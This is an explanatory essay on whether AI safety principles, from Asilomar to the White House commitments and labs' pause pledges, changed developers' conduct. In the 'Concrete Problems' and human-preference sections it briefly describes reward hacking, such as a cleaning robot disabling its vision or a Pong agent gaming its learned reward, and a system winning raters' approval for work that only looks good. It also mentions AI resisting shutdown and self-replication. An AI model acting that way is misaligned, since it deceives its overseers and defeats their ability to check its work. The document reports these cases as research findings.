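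| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Nearest Asilomar principles |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explanations after an AI causes harm or helps decide a court case |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Sharing AI's benefits; nothing on bias or discrimination |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Safety |
| Responsibility | 60 | Responsibility of designers and builders |
| Privacy | 47 | Control over personal data |

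The second row suggests that other drafters did not simply copy from Asilomar. Bias was a leading concern in later documents, but none of the twenty-three Asilomar principles mentions it. Some well-known lists were also older than Asilomar's. In 2016, Microsoft's chief executive published ten rules for AI, and the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group, published its "tenets".

Jobin and colleagues' eleven categories can't show how far the principles on catastrophic risk spread. They counted "safety" and "precaution" as avoiding harm, and "common good" as a form of doing good, so a rule about superintelligence would have gone in the same category as a rule about faulty software.

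An earlier comparison did keep the subject separate. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, collected 27 sets of principles from companies, governments and other bodies, again including FLI's. They used software to search for ten topics:

1. They chose keywords for each topic by hand. For advanced AI these were "AGI" and two spellings of "superintelligence".
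2. A language tool trained on news articles ranked other words by how similar their meanings were to each keyword.
3. The researchers read down each ranking and stopped at the first word that clearly meant something else. The words above it joined the list.
4. They marked a set of principles as covering a topic if any word on the topic's list appeared in it even once.

Most of the 27 sets did not cover AGI or superintelligence. The method counted a single passing mention as coverage, but it could miss a set whose drafter worried about losing control of AI without using any of the listed words. Zeng and colleagues also noticed that word searches can mislead. "Race" means competition between developers in the Asilomar principles, but a trade union federation listed it among the human characteristics that AI should not discriminate on. "Self-improvement" is a danger in FLI's list, whereas the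 Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence recommends it to its members.

People who read the documents got a similar result. For *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), two researchers read each of 112 documents published between January 2016 and July 2019 and scored it on 25 topics, with 0 for an absent topic, 1 for a minor mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. AGI and existential threats were among the six topics with the lowest scores. Social responsibility, transparency, bias, privacy and reliability scored highest. Schiff and colleagues also cite a study by Fjeld and others that found eight broadly similar themes in 36 documents.

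According to Schiff and colleagues, the few documents that discussed AGI and existential threats mostly called them uncertain or unrealistic, and not a current priority. An IBM researcher had helped to organise the Asilomar conference, and IBM published its own principles the same month. They stated that its systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", which is close to the strong assumptions about AI's limits that the Asilomar capability caution principle warns against.

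Governments followed the majority. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, announced that forty-two countries had adopted its AI principles. These cover inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. They don't mention superintelligence. By 2020 the idea that AI should have principles had reached level 2 almost everywhere, but most people writing them had left out the danger that drew MIRI, FHI and FLI to the subject.

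### Cooperation between competitors

Documents are easy to produce, so conduct is a better test of whether the principles had any effect. Hassabis, Amodei, Sutskever and Musk all signed the race avoidance principle, under which teams should cooperate on safety. If witnesses at the OpenAI trial remembered correctly, Musk was arguing thirteen months after the conference that it was pointless to worry about safety while rivals did not.

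Some signatories also founded new competitors after signing: Amodei co-founded Anthropic, Musk founded xAI and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. This didn't break the principle, which concerns how teams compete and not how many there are. In FHI's racing model, though, each extra team usually makes disaster more likely.

FLI itself concluded that developers were not following the principles. In its open letter of March 2023, it quoted the importance principle, which calls for planning and management to match AI's possible effects, and said this was "not happening". It said the labs were locked in an "out-of-control race" and asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading lab agreed. Musk signed the letter in the same month he incorporated xAI.

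Developers did eventually cooperate to some extent. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of the most capable systems. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searched the public documents of sixteen companies for evidence of safety work up to the end of 2024. Nine could show that they shared safety information with other companies. Seven belonged to a body that demonstrably passed on information about risks, in most cases the Forum.

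This is roughly what the principle asked for, but Asilomar is an unlikely cause. In July, the month the Forum began, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including all four of the Forum's founders. One of the commitments was to set up or join a body for sharing safety information. The White House's request explains the timing far better than a list that some of the companies' employees had signed six and a half years earlier.

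Sharing information also does not show that companies stopped cutting corners, because two rivals can tell each other about a danger and still shorten their tests to release a product first.

### Machines that help to build machines

The principle on recursive self-improvement called for strict controls, but in 2017 it applied to hardly anything. AI systems now write much of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. This resembles the process Good imagined in 1965, although people still decide what to train and when.

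A developer could argue that the principle still doesn't apply, because it covers systems "designed to" improve themselves, and companies sell their models as general assistants that happen to be good at AI research. Thousands of copies of a model could be working on the next one without anyone having designed a self-improving machine in the sense probably intended in 2017.

Governments have since tried narrower wording. The White House commitments of 2023 asked companies to test their models for a list of dangers, including the ability to copy themselves. Wang and colleagues found only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with published evidence of testing for everything on the list.

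The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, borrows some of the same language. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks to consider. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks, and the EU can fine those that don't. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only inside the company, where AI does most of its AI research.

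Both laws put a form of this norm at level 4 but leave "strict" largely undefined. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise the developer for breaking it but not simply for writing a weak one. A cautious company may therefore take on more legal risk than a careless one, because it has promised more.

The Asilomar principles may have contributed to later policy on self-replicating AI. The principles, the White House commitments and the AI Act all use some form of the word "self-replicate" and treat the ability as a danger in itself. But Yudkowsky had been writing about self-improving machines since 2000, and by 2023 several labs were testing for such abilities on their own initiative. Officials could have got the idea from any of these sources.

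### Google's promise about weapons

Autonomous weapons provide the best evidence for the view that a public norm can change a company's behaviour. The Asilomar principle on them is only that people should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. It followed FLI's 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

In 2018 Google's employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone video. Thousands signed a petition against the contract and some resigned. That June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published its own AI principles. In them it promised not to build AI for weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, though it said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas.

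In October 2018 Google pulled out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. Most norms of the period lack this kind of evidence, in which a large developer cites a written principle as a reason for giving up the chance of a great deal of money. Google also said it lacked some of the government certifications the work required, so it might have lost the contract anyway.

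The written principle was Google's own, not FLI's, and Google's employees had forced the company to write it. Unlike MIRI, FHI and FLI, they could stop working for Google. The 2015 letter may have helped persuade them that the cause was respectable, but they were protesting against a particular contract that their own colleagues were carrying out.

That summer, DeepMind and its founders made a more specific promise by signing an FLI pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. An outside group had written a rule that a leading developer accepted in its own name. But DeepMind's founders hardly needed persuading, since they had already insisted on excluding military uses when they sold the company to Google in 2014.

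Google left its promise on weapons in place for more than six years, then dropped it in February 2025. By then OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had opened their models to American defence agencies. Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, defended the new policy in a blog post that cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Hassabis had signed the Asilomar principles eight years earlier, and he was now citing a race as a reason to lift a restriction, though lifting it is different from building an autonomous weapon. In 2026 Google made a new agreement with the US military.

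The promise had therefore reached level 3 (followed in practice) and then fallen back. Keeping it had probably cost Google little while few customers wanted military AI. Once competitors started selling military AI, keeping the promise meant losing business, and no law or contract prevented Google from dropping it.

The leaders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) seem to have drawn the same lesson. In February 2026, after the US Department of War issued an ultimatum over the use of AI, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, argued in a statement published by the institute that a company's own rules did not protect the public well enough. He called on lawmakers to write the limits into law.

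More than a decade of UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons has not produced a treaty. Governments took up the subject at the UN in 2013, before FLI existed, so FLI joined a campaign that diplomats and human rights groups had already started.

### Did any developer act because of Asilomar?

Showing that the principles changed a developer's conduct would require a dated record in which the developer gives them as a reason. FLI had a strong incentive to publicise such a case. Its August 2018 announcement lists research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI who had endorsed the principles, and describes them as the most widely adopted effort of their kind. It doesn't mention anyone delaying a product, adding a test or abandoning a project. The Californian committee's 2023 analysis also gives signature totals but no example of compliance.

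This does not prove that the principles had no effect. A researcher who signed might have raised a concern in a meeting or chosen a different project without leaving a record. The AI Index reported in 2021 that the field had few ways of measuring how public discussion about AI affected the technology, so a modest influence could easily have gone unnoticed.

Developers' publicly visible decisions have more immediate explanations than the Asilomar principles, such as a staff protest at Google or a request from the White House. OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which promises cooperation late in a race to AGI, is the developer policy closest to the principles, but OpenAI's founders had been discussing such questions since 2015.

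The signatories also signed as individuals, not on behalf of their companies. Hassabis could sign without committing Google, and LeCun without committing Facebook. To hold Google to the list in 2025, a critic would have had to argue that a scientist's personal endorsement bound his employer, and nothing in the principles supports that.

### Why principles alone might fail

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, offered a general explanation for this sort of disappointment. Many drafters of AI principles had ended up with something like the four classic principles of medical ethics, which ask doctors to do good, avoid harm, respect patients' choices and treat people fairly. Those principles have real influence in hospitals. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that they work there because of four things that AI development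 lacks:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no patient. Their companies' main legal duty is to shareholders.
- Medicine has centuries of argument about what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and has revised it since into a very detailed document. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of a good developer.
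- Hospitals have tested ways of turning a principle into a decision, such as ethics committees and professional boards that study hard cases. Comparable methods for AI had mostly stayed in universities.
- A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, and the patient can sue. A software engineer needs no licence in most countries, and a professional body can do little more than expel a member.

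Research on other professions supports the last point. Mittelstadt cites a study which found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, made little difference to the decisions of software engineers and students. A review of many studies found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes worked only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

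Mittelstadt was writing mainly about fairness, privacy and similar matters, and his four reasons apply unevenly to catastrophe. The first is weaker, because developers and the public share the aim of avoiding human extinction, which would kill them all. That shared aim may not be enough. In FHI's racing model, teams that all dread a disaster will still risk one if they dislike the thought of a rival succeeding. The third reason is stronger for catastrophic risk than for fairness. By 2019 researchers had several competing ways to measure bias in a hiring program, but nobody knew how to verify that a superintelligence would keep to human values.

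He also suspected that principles could do harm. When companies commit to high-level ethics, he wrote, they give policymakers a reason not to pass new regulations. If he was right, outsiders who collected executives' signatures might have delayed the laws they later wanted. He saw "some cause for hope" in the protests by Google's staff, but thought it unacceptable for the public to depend on developers' consciences or on fear of bad publicity. Google's change of policy in 2025 supports his view.

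Defenders of soft norms can reply that legislators seldom start from nothing, and that an agreed list gives them words and ideas to work with. Schiff and colleagues provide some support for this. More than half of the government documents they read discussed specific laws in detail, compared with about a third of those from non-governmental groups and a fifth of those from companies. The governments were often trying to prepare for future regulation, and some of them cited principles that non-governmental groups had written. Norms also came before law in medicine, where American researchers had codes of ethics long before Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974.

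But Congress acted in response to scandals, above all the Tuskegee study, in which researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated. The codes had not prevented the abuse, though they gave lawmakers something to build on afterwards. That kind of help would be of little use if the first serious accident with a superintelligence might leave no chance to respond.

California's experience is a fair test of the reply, and the result is mixed. The legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018 and passed a law on catastrophic risk from AI seven years later, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation. The 2018 vote shows that legislators had no objection to the ideas, but it is much harder to argue that the vote brought the law closer.

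### Promises that outsiders could score

The White House commitments of 2023 were voluntary too, but President Biden's officials obtained them from named companies. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, reporting their limitations and researching their effects on society.

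Named companies had made fairly definite promises, so Wang and colleagues could score each company's performance, which nobody could have done for Asilomar. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's wording. Two researchers independently answered every question for each of the sixteen companies. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

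The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The answers to individual questions are more revealing:

| What the company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a body for sharing safety information | 16 |
| It shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
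| It shares non-public safety information with the government | 2 |
| It tests its models for every danger on the White House's list | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect threats from its own staff | 1 |
| It supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. All sixteen counted as members of a suitable body because they had joined a government-run consortium. Far fewer did the things that take effort and don't attract customers. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting their models from theft, and eleven scored zero.

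These scores measure what companies disclosed, which is not quite the same as what they did. Wang and colleagues used only material the companies had published, and a firm with excellent security may have good reasons not to disclose its details. Other scores are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but several of them had no products that generate either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

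The commitments had some of the faults of the Asilomar principles. Companies promised to "empower" their safety teams and to "advance" privacy, and the researchers had to decide for themselves what would count as doing so. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then available. DeepMind's ethics board had the same weakness, since its powers concerned an AGI that did not exist. The White House partly corrected this weakness in the commitments in September, when it told the next group of companies that they would apply to any model more powerful than a company's own best one. It never set up a way to monitor compliance.

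Still, the scores give companies some reason to care, since a company that scored 13% can be embarrassed and a rival that scored 83% can boast. Unlike FLI in 2017, the White House could also threaten regulation, at least implicitly, because the companies had promised to keep to the commitments until laws on the same subjects came into force.

The study does not establish whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of what those companies promised the White House was already their practice. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making any such promise, distinguishing what they did because of it from what they would have done anyway.

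## What changed once labs employed safety researchers?

From 2016, a few people who shared the outsiders' concerns worked at Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI. They could experiment on modern AI systems, and their colleagues could hardly dismiss them as amateurs. Their record up to 2020 is the closest available comparison for what MIRI, FHI and FLI achieved from outside.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

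In June 2016 six researchers published a list of safety problems that they thought were ready for experiments. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

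| Problem | What the robot might do | Closest older worry |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can then clean faster | Bostrom's paperclip maker, which cares about nothing but paperclips |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | An AI that seizes control of its reward signal |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because it can't ask about every object | Wiener's factory owner, who finds out too late what his machine has done |
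| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop | Mainly a topic in mainstream machine learning |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Mainly a topic in mainstream machine learning |

Amodei and colleagues cited MIRI and FHI but thought talk of superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. In their version of Omohundro's argument about resources, a designer who rewards a robot only for moving a box has in effect made it indifferent to everything else in the room.

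Framed this way, the problem is one an engineer can try to fix, and the researchers considered several solutions. Designers could penalise the robot for any change to the room, but it would then also try to stop other people from changing things. They could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. They could also penalise the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. But one standard measure of influence counts a button that cuts off power to a million homes as a single yes-or-no choice, and a robot might smash the vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

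Each fix in MIRI's work on the shutdown button had likewise created a new bad incentive. The 2016 list differed in proposing tests that researchers could run immediately. One was to train a speech recogniser to accurately estimate its own uncertainty, then test it on noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents.

MIRI had set conditions under which a developer should give up a project, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made no demands of companies. This probably helped it win Google Brain's support. Google Brain encouraged its staff to publish the paper, and it is hard to imagine the company doing the same for a paper on when Google should give up a project.

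Others soon took up the problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind researchers, tested two standard learning programs in small simulated worlds built around them. Both programs became good at earning the visible reward but failed where it left out something the designers wanted. In 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* still used the list and its cleaning robot to explain AI accidents.

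### Learning from 900 comparisons

A year after the list came out, OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint experiment on one way to tell a machine what people want, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Christiano and Amodei, who had both moved to OpenAI by then, worked on it with DeepMind's Shane Legg and others. The paper starts from the difficulty of writing a reward for a task such as scrambling an egg. A simple formula may reward something other than what its designer wanted, and the paper links this problem to the concerns of Bostrom and Russell.

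Their method replaces the formula with a person's judgement:

1. A program acts in a simulated world, more or less at random to begin with.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network learns from these choices to score behaviour, giving higher scores to the kind of thing people prefer.
4. The program practises to raise its score. This produces new clips for people to compare, which improve the scoring in turn.

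The scores also predict how people will choose. If the second network gives clip A a total of *a* and clip B a total of *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

Equal totals give 50%, and totals of 2 and 1 give 73%. The gap between the totals determines the prediction, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. The researchers also assumed people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

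| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 for each | Usually close to training on the task's true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 for each | Mixed: better than training on the true score in a driving game, but stuck on the first level of Q*bert |
| Making a simulated robot do backflips | 900, in less than an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |

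The backflip is the most telling result because it is unclear how anyone would write a formula for one. The method was also cheap. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for one Atari run at about $25.

The method could still go wrong in the way the 2016 list had described. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, one program learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Regular human feedback prevented this, but it works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad. The researchers suspected that short clips of Q*bert had confused the raters. A system that knows much more than its judges could win their approval for work that only looks good.

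OpenAI later used a version of this method, learning from human preferences, to train ChatGPT. It became the most widely used idea from the safety researchers of this period, but its spread is weak evidence of a safety norm. The method made the product more pleasant to use, so even a company unaware of the arguments about AI safety would have had reason to adopt it.

### Could the insiders have done this alone?

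Some of the ways outside work reached the labs are documented. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* quotes MIRI's call for systems that learn what to value, a problem MIRI considered vital. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) thanked Nate Soares and MIRI for that agenda in its guide to research questions for 2015 grant applicants. "Concrete Problems" acknowledges one of those grants, which went to Christiano. In that paper, Amodei and colleagues also thanked Toby Ord of FHI, Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI and Daniel Dewey, who had worked at FHI, for their help. Nothing this specific connects the Asilomar principles to any developer's decision.

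However, the methods came largely from elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of academic research on learning from people's ratings and said they followed the basic approach of papers from 2012 and 2014. They extended it to modern neural networks and harder tasks. Russell and Andrew Ng had published a method for inferring a reward from behaviour in 2000, the year Yudkowsky co-founded his institute. There was also already substantial research on safe exploration and distributional shift.

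Even without MIRI, someone would therefore probably have trained neural networks on human preferences, perhaps a few years later, because companies needed this for their products. Companies had a less obvious reason in 2016 to pay anyone to study side effects or how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, since no product was failing for lack of that work. Outsiders had given people like Christiano a reason to choose these problems early. They had also trained some of the labs' staff, including several key researchers who had moved there from MIRI and FHI.

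The insiders contributed expertise that the outsiders mostly lacked. A university could have afforded $25 of computing, so money was not the obstacle. But MIRI's agenda, which the Centre for Effective Altruism described as still the largest coherent research project in the field at the start of 2017, put little emphasis on deep learning. In the same article, the Centre urged the field to develop more lead researchers within the AI profession who could advance the "Concrete Problems" agenda.

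### A promise to stop competing

Research did not restrict what the labs could build, but a promise OpenAI made in its April 2018 Charter might have. OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race to AGI without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

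This is much more definite than the Asilomar principle on race avoidance, because one company said what it would do and roughly when. It could also make a large difference in FHI's racing model. When two bitter enemies race without knowing either team's capability, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster. If one drops out, the other has no rival and can choose complete safety. With three teams, one withdrawal lowers the risk only from 67% to 50%.

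The promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival deserved its help. DeepMind was the most likely candidate in 2018, but OpenAI's founders distrusted Hassabis and could have refused to help him without breaking the Charter. OpenAI would also have had to estimate a competitor's chances of reaching AGI from outside, and a competitor close to AGI would have had good reason to hide its progress.

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

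Nobody has tested the promise to stop competing. OpenAI still cited it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as one of the arrangements meant to keep its incentives in line with a good outcome. The five principles in Altman's *Our principles* (2026) do not include it. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He does not say what would start such a period, or that OpenAI would let someone else finish first. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted that the new principles give much more weight to economic benefits than the Charter did.

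### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI's other experiment was to withhold a model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, but published only a small version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. It was "not sure that it is the right decision today", but thought that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish. It cited its Charter, in which it had predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing.

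Dario Amodei and Miles Brundage helped write the GPT-2 announcement. Brundage had left FHI for OpenAI the year before. Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's work on AI governance, commented on a draft. People from the outside groups were therefore involved, but they had spent most of their time on the danger that an AI system might resist being switched off, which nobody thought GPT-2 might do.

Staged release was not the original plan. As MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI revised its position in May and began to publish larger and larger versions. A model's size here is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts:

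| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, by the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang in The Gradient, objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Zhang agreed that society should restrict physically destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but he thought that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, he argued, while Photoshop has done little harm because everyone knows what it does. Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too incoherent to be dangerous. In the story about unicorns that OpenAI used to show off the model,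 the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He worried most that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end the open culture that had helped AI research progress so quickly.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI against the Photoshop comparison, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release because few people had done so carefully, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

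Some critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity with GPT-2. A former OpenAI intern discussed this accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) and thought the model's abilities, at least, were real. In late 2016 he had searched his own language model's output for a single plausible sentence, so he was shocked by the story GPT-2 wrote about unicorns.

Zhang and OpenAI disagreed less than it seemed. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. OpenAI published everything within nine months, though it never committed to a date.

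A few other developers followed OpenAI's example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI (with the University of Washington) and AI21 Labs held back larger versions of similar models. By then, OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-sized copy. The Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group, started a project on publication norms.

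The Allen Institute is the most interesting of these for judging outsiders' influence. Its head, Oren Etzioni, had argued publicly that superintelligence was not a threat, yet the institute adopted a safety practice that came from people who believed it was one. However, it was following another developer's example, and it gave up very little by holding back a research model. The practice also addressed a danger the institute already took seriously, since its researchers were studying how to detect machine-written propaganda. Nvidia, meanwhile, trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2.

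By November other developers had released larger models, so there was little reason to withhold the full GPT-2. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the half-sized version, which was already public. OpenAI said it had kept to its release schedule mainly to give future developers a test case.

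Altman now calls the fear about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing each more capable system so that society can adapt to it. Concern about safety, previously a reason to withhold models, thus became a reason to release them. Gradual release may well be safer than releasing a powerful system all at once. It also suits a company that sells access to its models, so it proved easier to sustain than withholding them.

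### MIRI stops publishing

MIRI had adopted a much stricter publication policy three months before GPT-2. In MIRI's *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would share a result outside MIRI only after an explicit decision to share it.

Soares feared that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation, makes computing more reliable but no faster, and a safety idea of that kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory, however, helped researchers invent machine learning that can recognise pictures of cats. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI had found. Researchers had also reported that they thought more freely in private, where they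 didn't have to worry about the consequences of every idea.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money, work with others and get useful criticism. He accepted most of these because MIRI no longer saw persuasion as its job. When MIRI said it was doing alignment research, he wrote, "we really genuinely don't mean outreach". Many other people were now trying to influence the field, and he thought MIRI was better suited to working on the underlying problem.

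Few other safety researchers followed MIRI. OpenAI had set out a different policy in its Charter, where it said it expected to publish less of its general research but to make a point of sharing its safety work. That fits FHI's racing model, in which better safety methods help every team. This policy works only if people can tell safety research from research that makes AI more powerful, and Soares doubted that they could. The history of learning from human preferences gives his doubt some support, since a method meant to communicate human goals also helped make chatbots a successful business.

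Secrecy did little for MIRI's influence. Outsiders who publish nothing can change how developers work only by telling them privately. MIRI's plan had come to depend on a safety-minded developer. Soares imagined holding results back until they were clearer, or until a project with "a commitment to the common good" and enough concern for security asked for them.

### Promises to pause

Several leading AI companies had said they would unilaterally pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges, some by making a pause depend on what their competitors did. Its reviewers singled out version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly capable models, and urged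 Anthropic to reverse its retreat.

Anthropic still ranked first of the nine companies, with a C+ overall. It received a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks, and no company scored higher. Six of the nine received an F in that category, according to the scorecard in the Future of Life Institute's summary.

A company can easily defend a promise to pause only if its competitors do, because if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead and the world may be no safer. Musk's reported remark about sheep and wolves followed similar reasoning. But if two companies each make this promise, both can carry on past every threshold without breaking their word.

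Company leaders can also overrule their safety staff. The reviewers recommended that OpenAI take away its leadership's power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body within Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. DeepMind's founders had tried to settle that question when they sold the company in 2014. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

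FLI is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that FLI has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. They include Stuart Russell, who helped plan the Puerto Rico conference. FLI's overall grades are matters of judgement, but anyone can check whether a company has rewritten a published promise.

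Axios printed only one company's reply, from Mistral, which received the lowest score and was not among the four that had retreated on pausing. Mistral said the index penalises developers who publish their models for others to adapt, because customers can then build in the safety controls they need. It added that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was also a danger. The complaint about the scoring is reasonable, but the reply doesn't address the pause pledges.

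The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, and the leading labs' position shifted again that autumn. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described the two companies' support for a slowdown as a rare agreement between major labs on something so important, but saw other forces still pushing for speed. Burke, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. If rivals agreed to slow down together, they would meet the condition some of them had set for pausing, and could no longer cite one another as a reason to continue.
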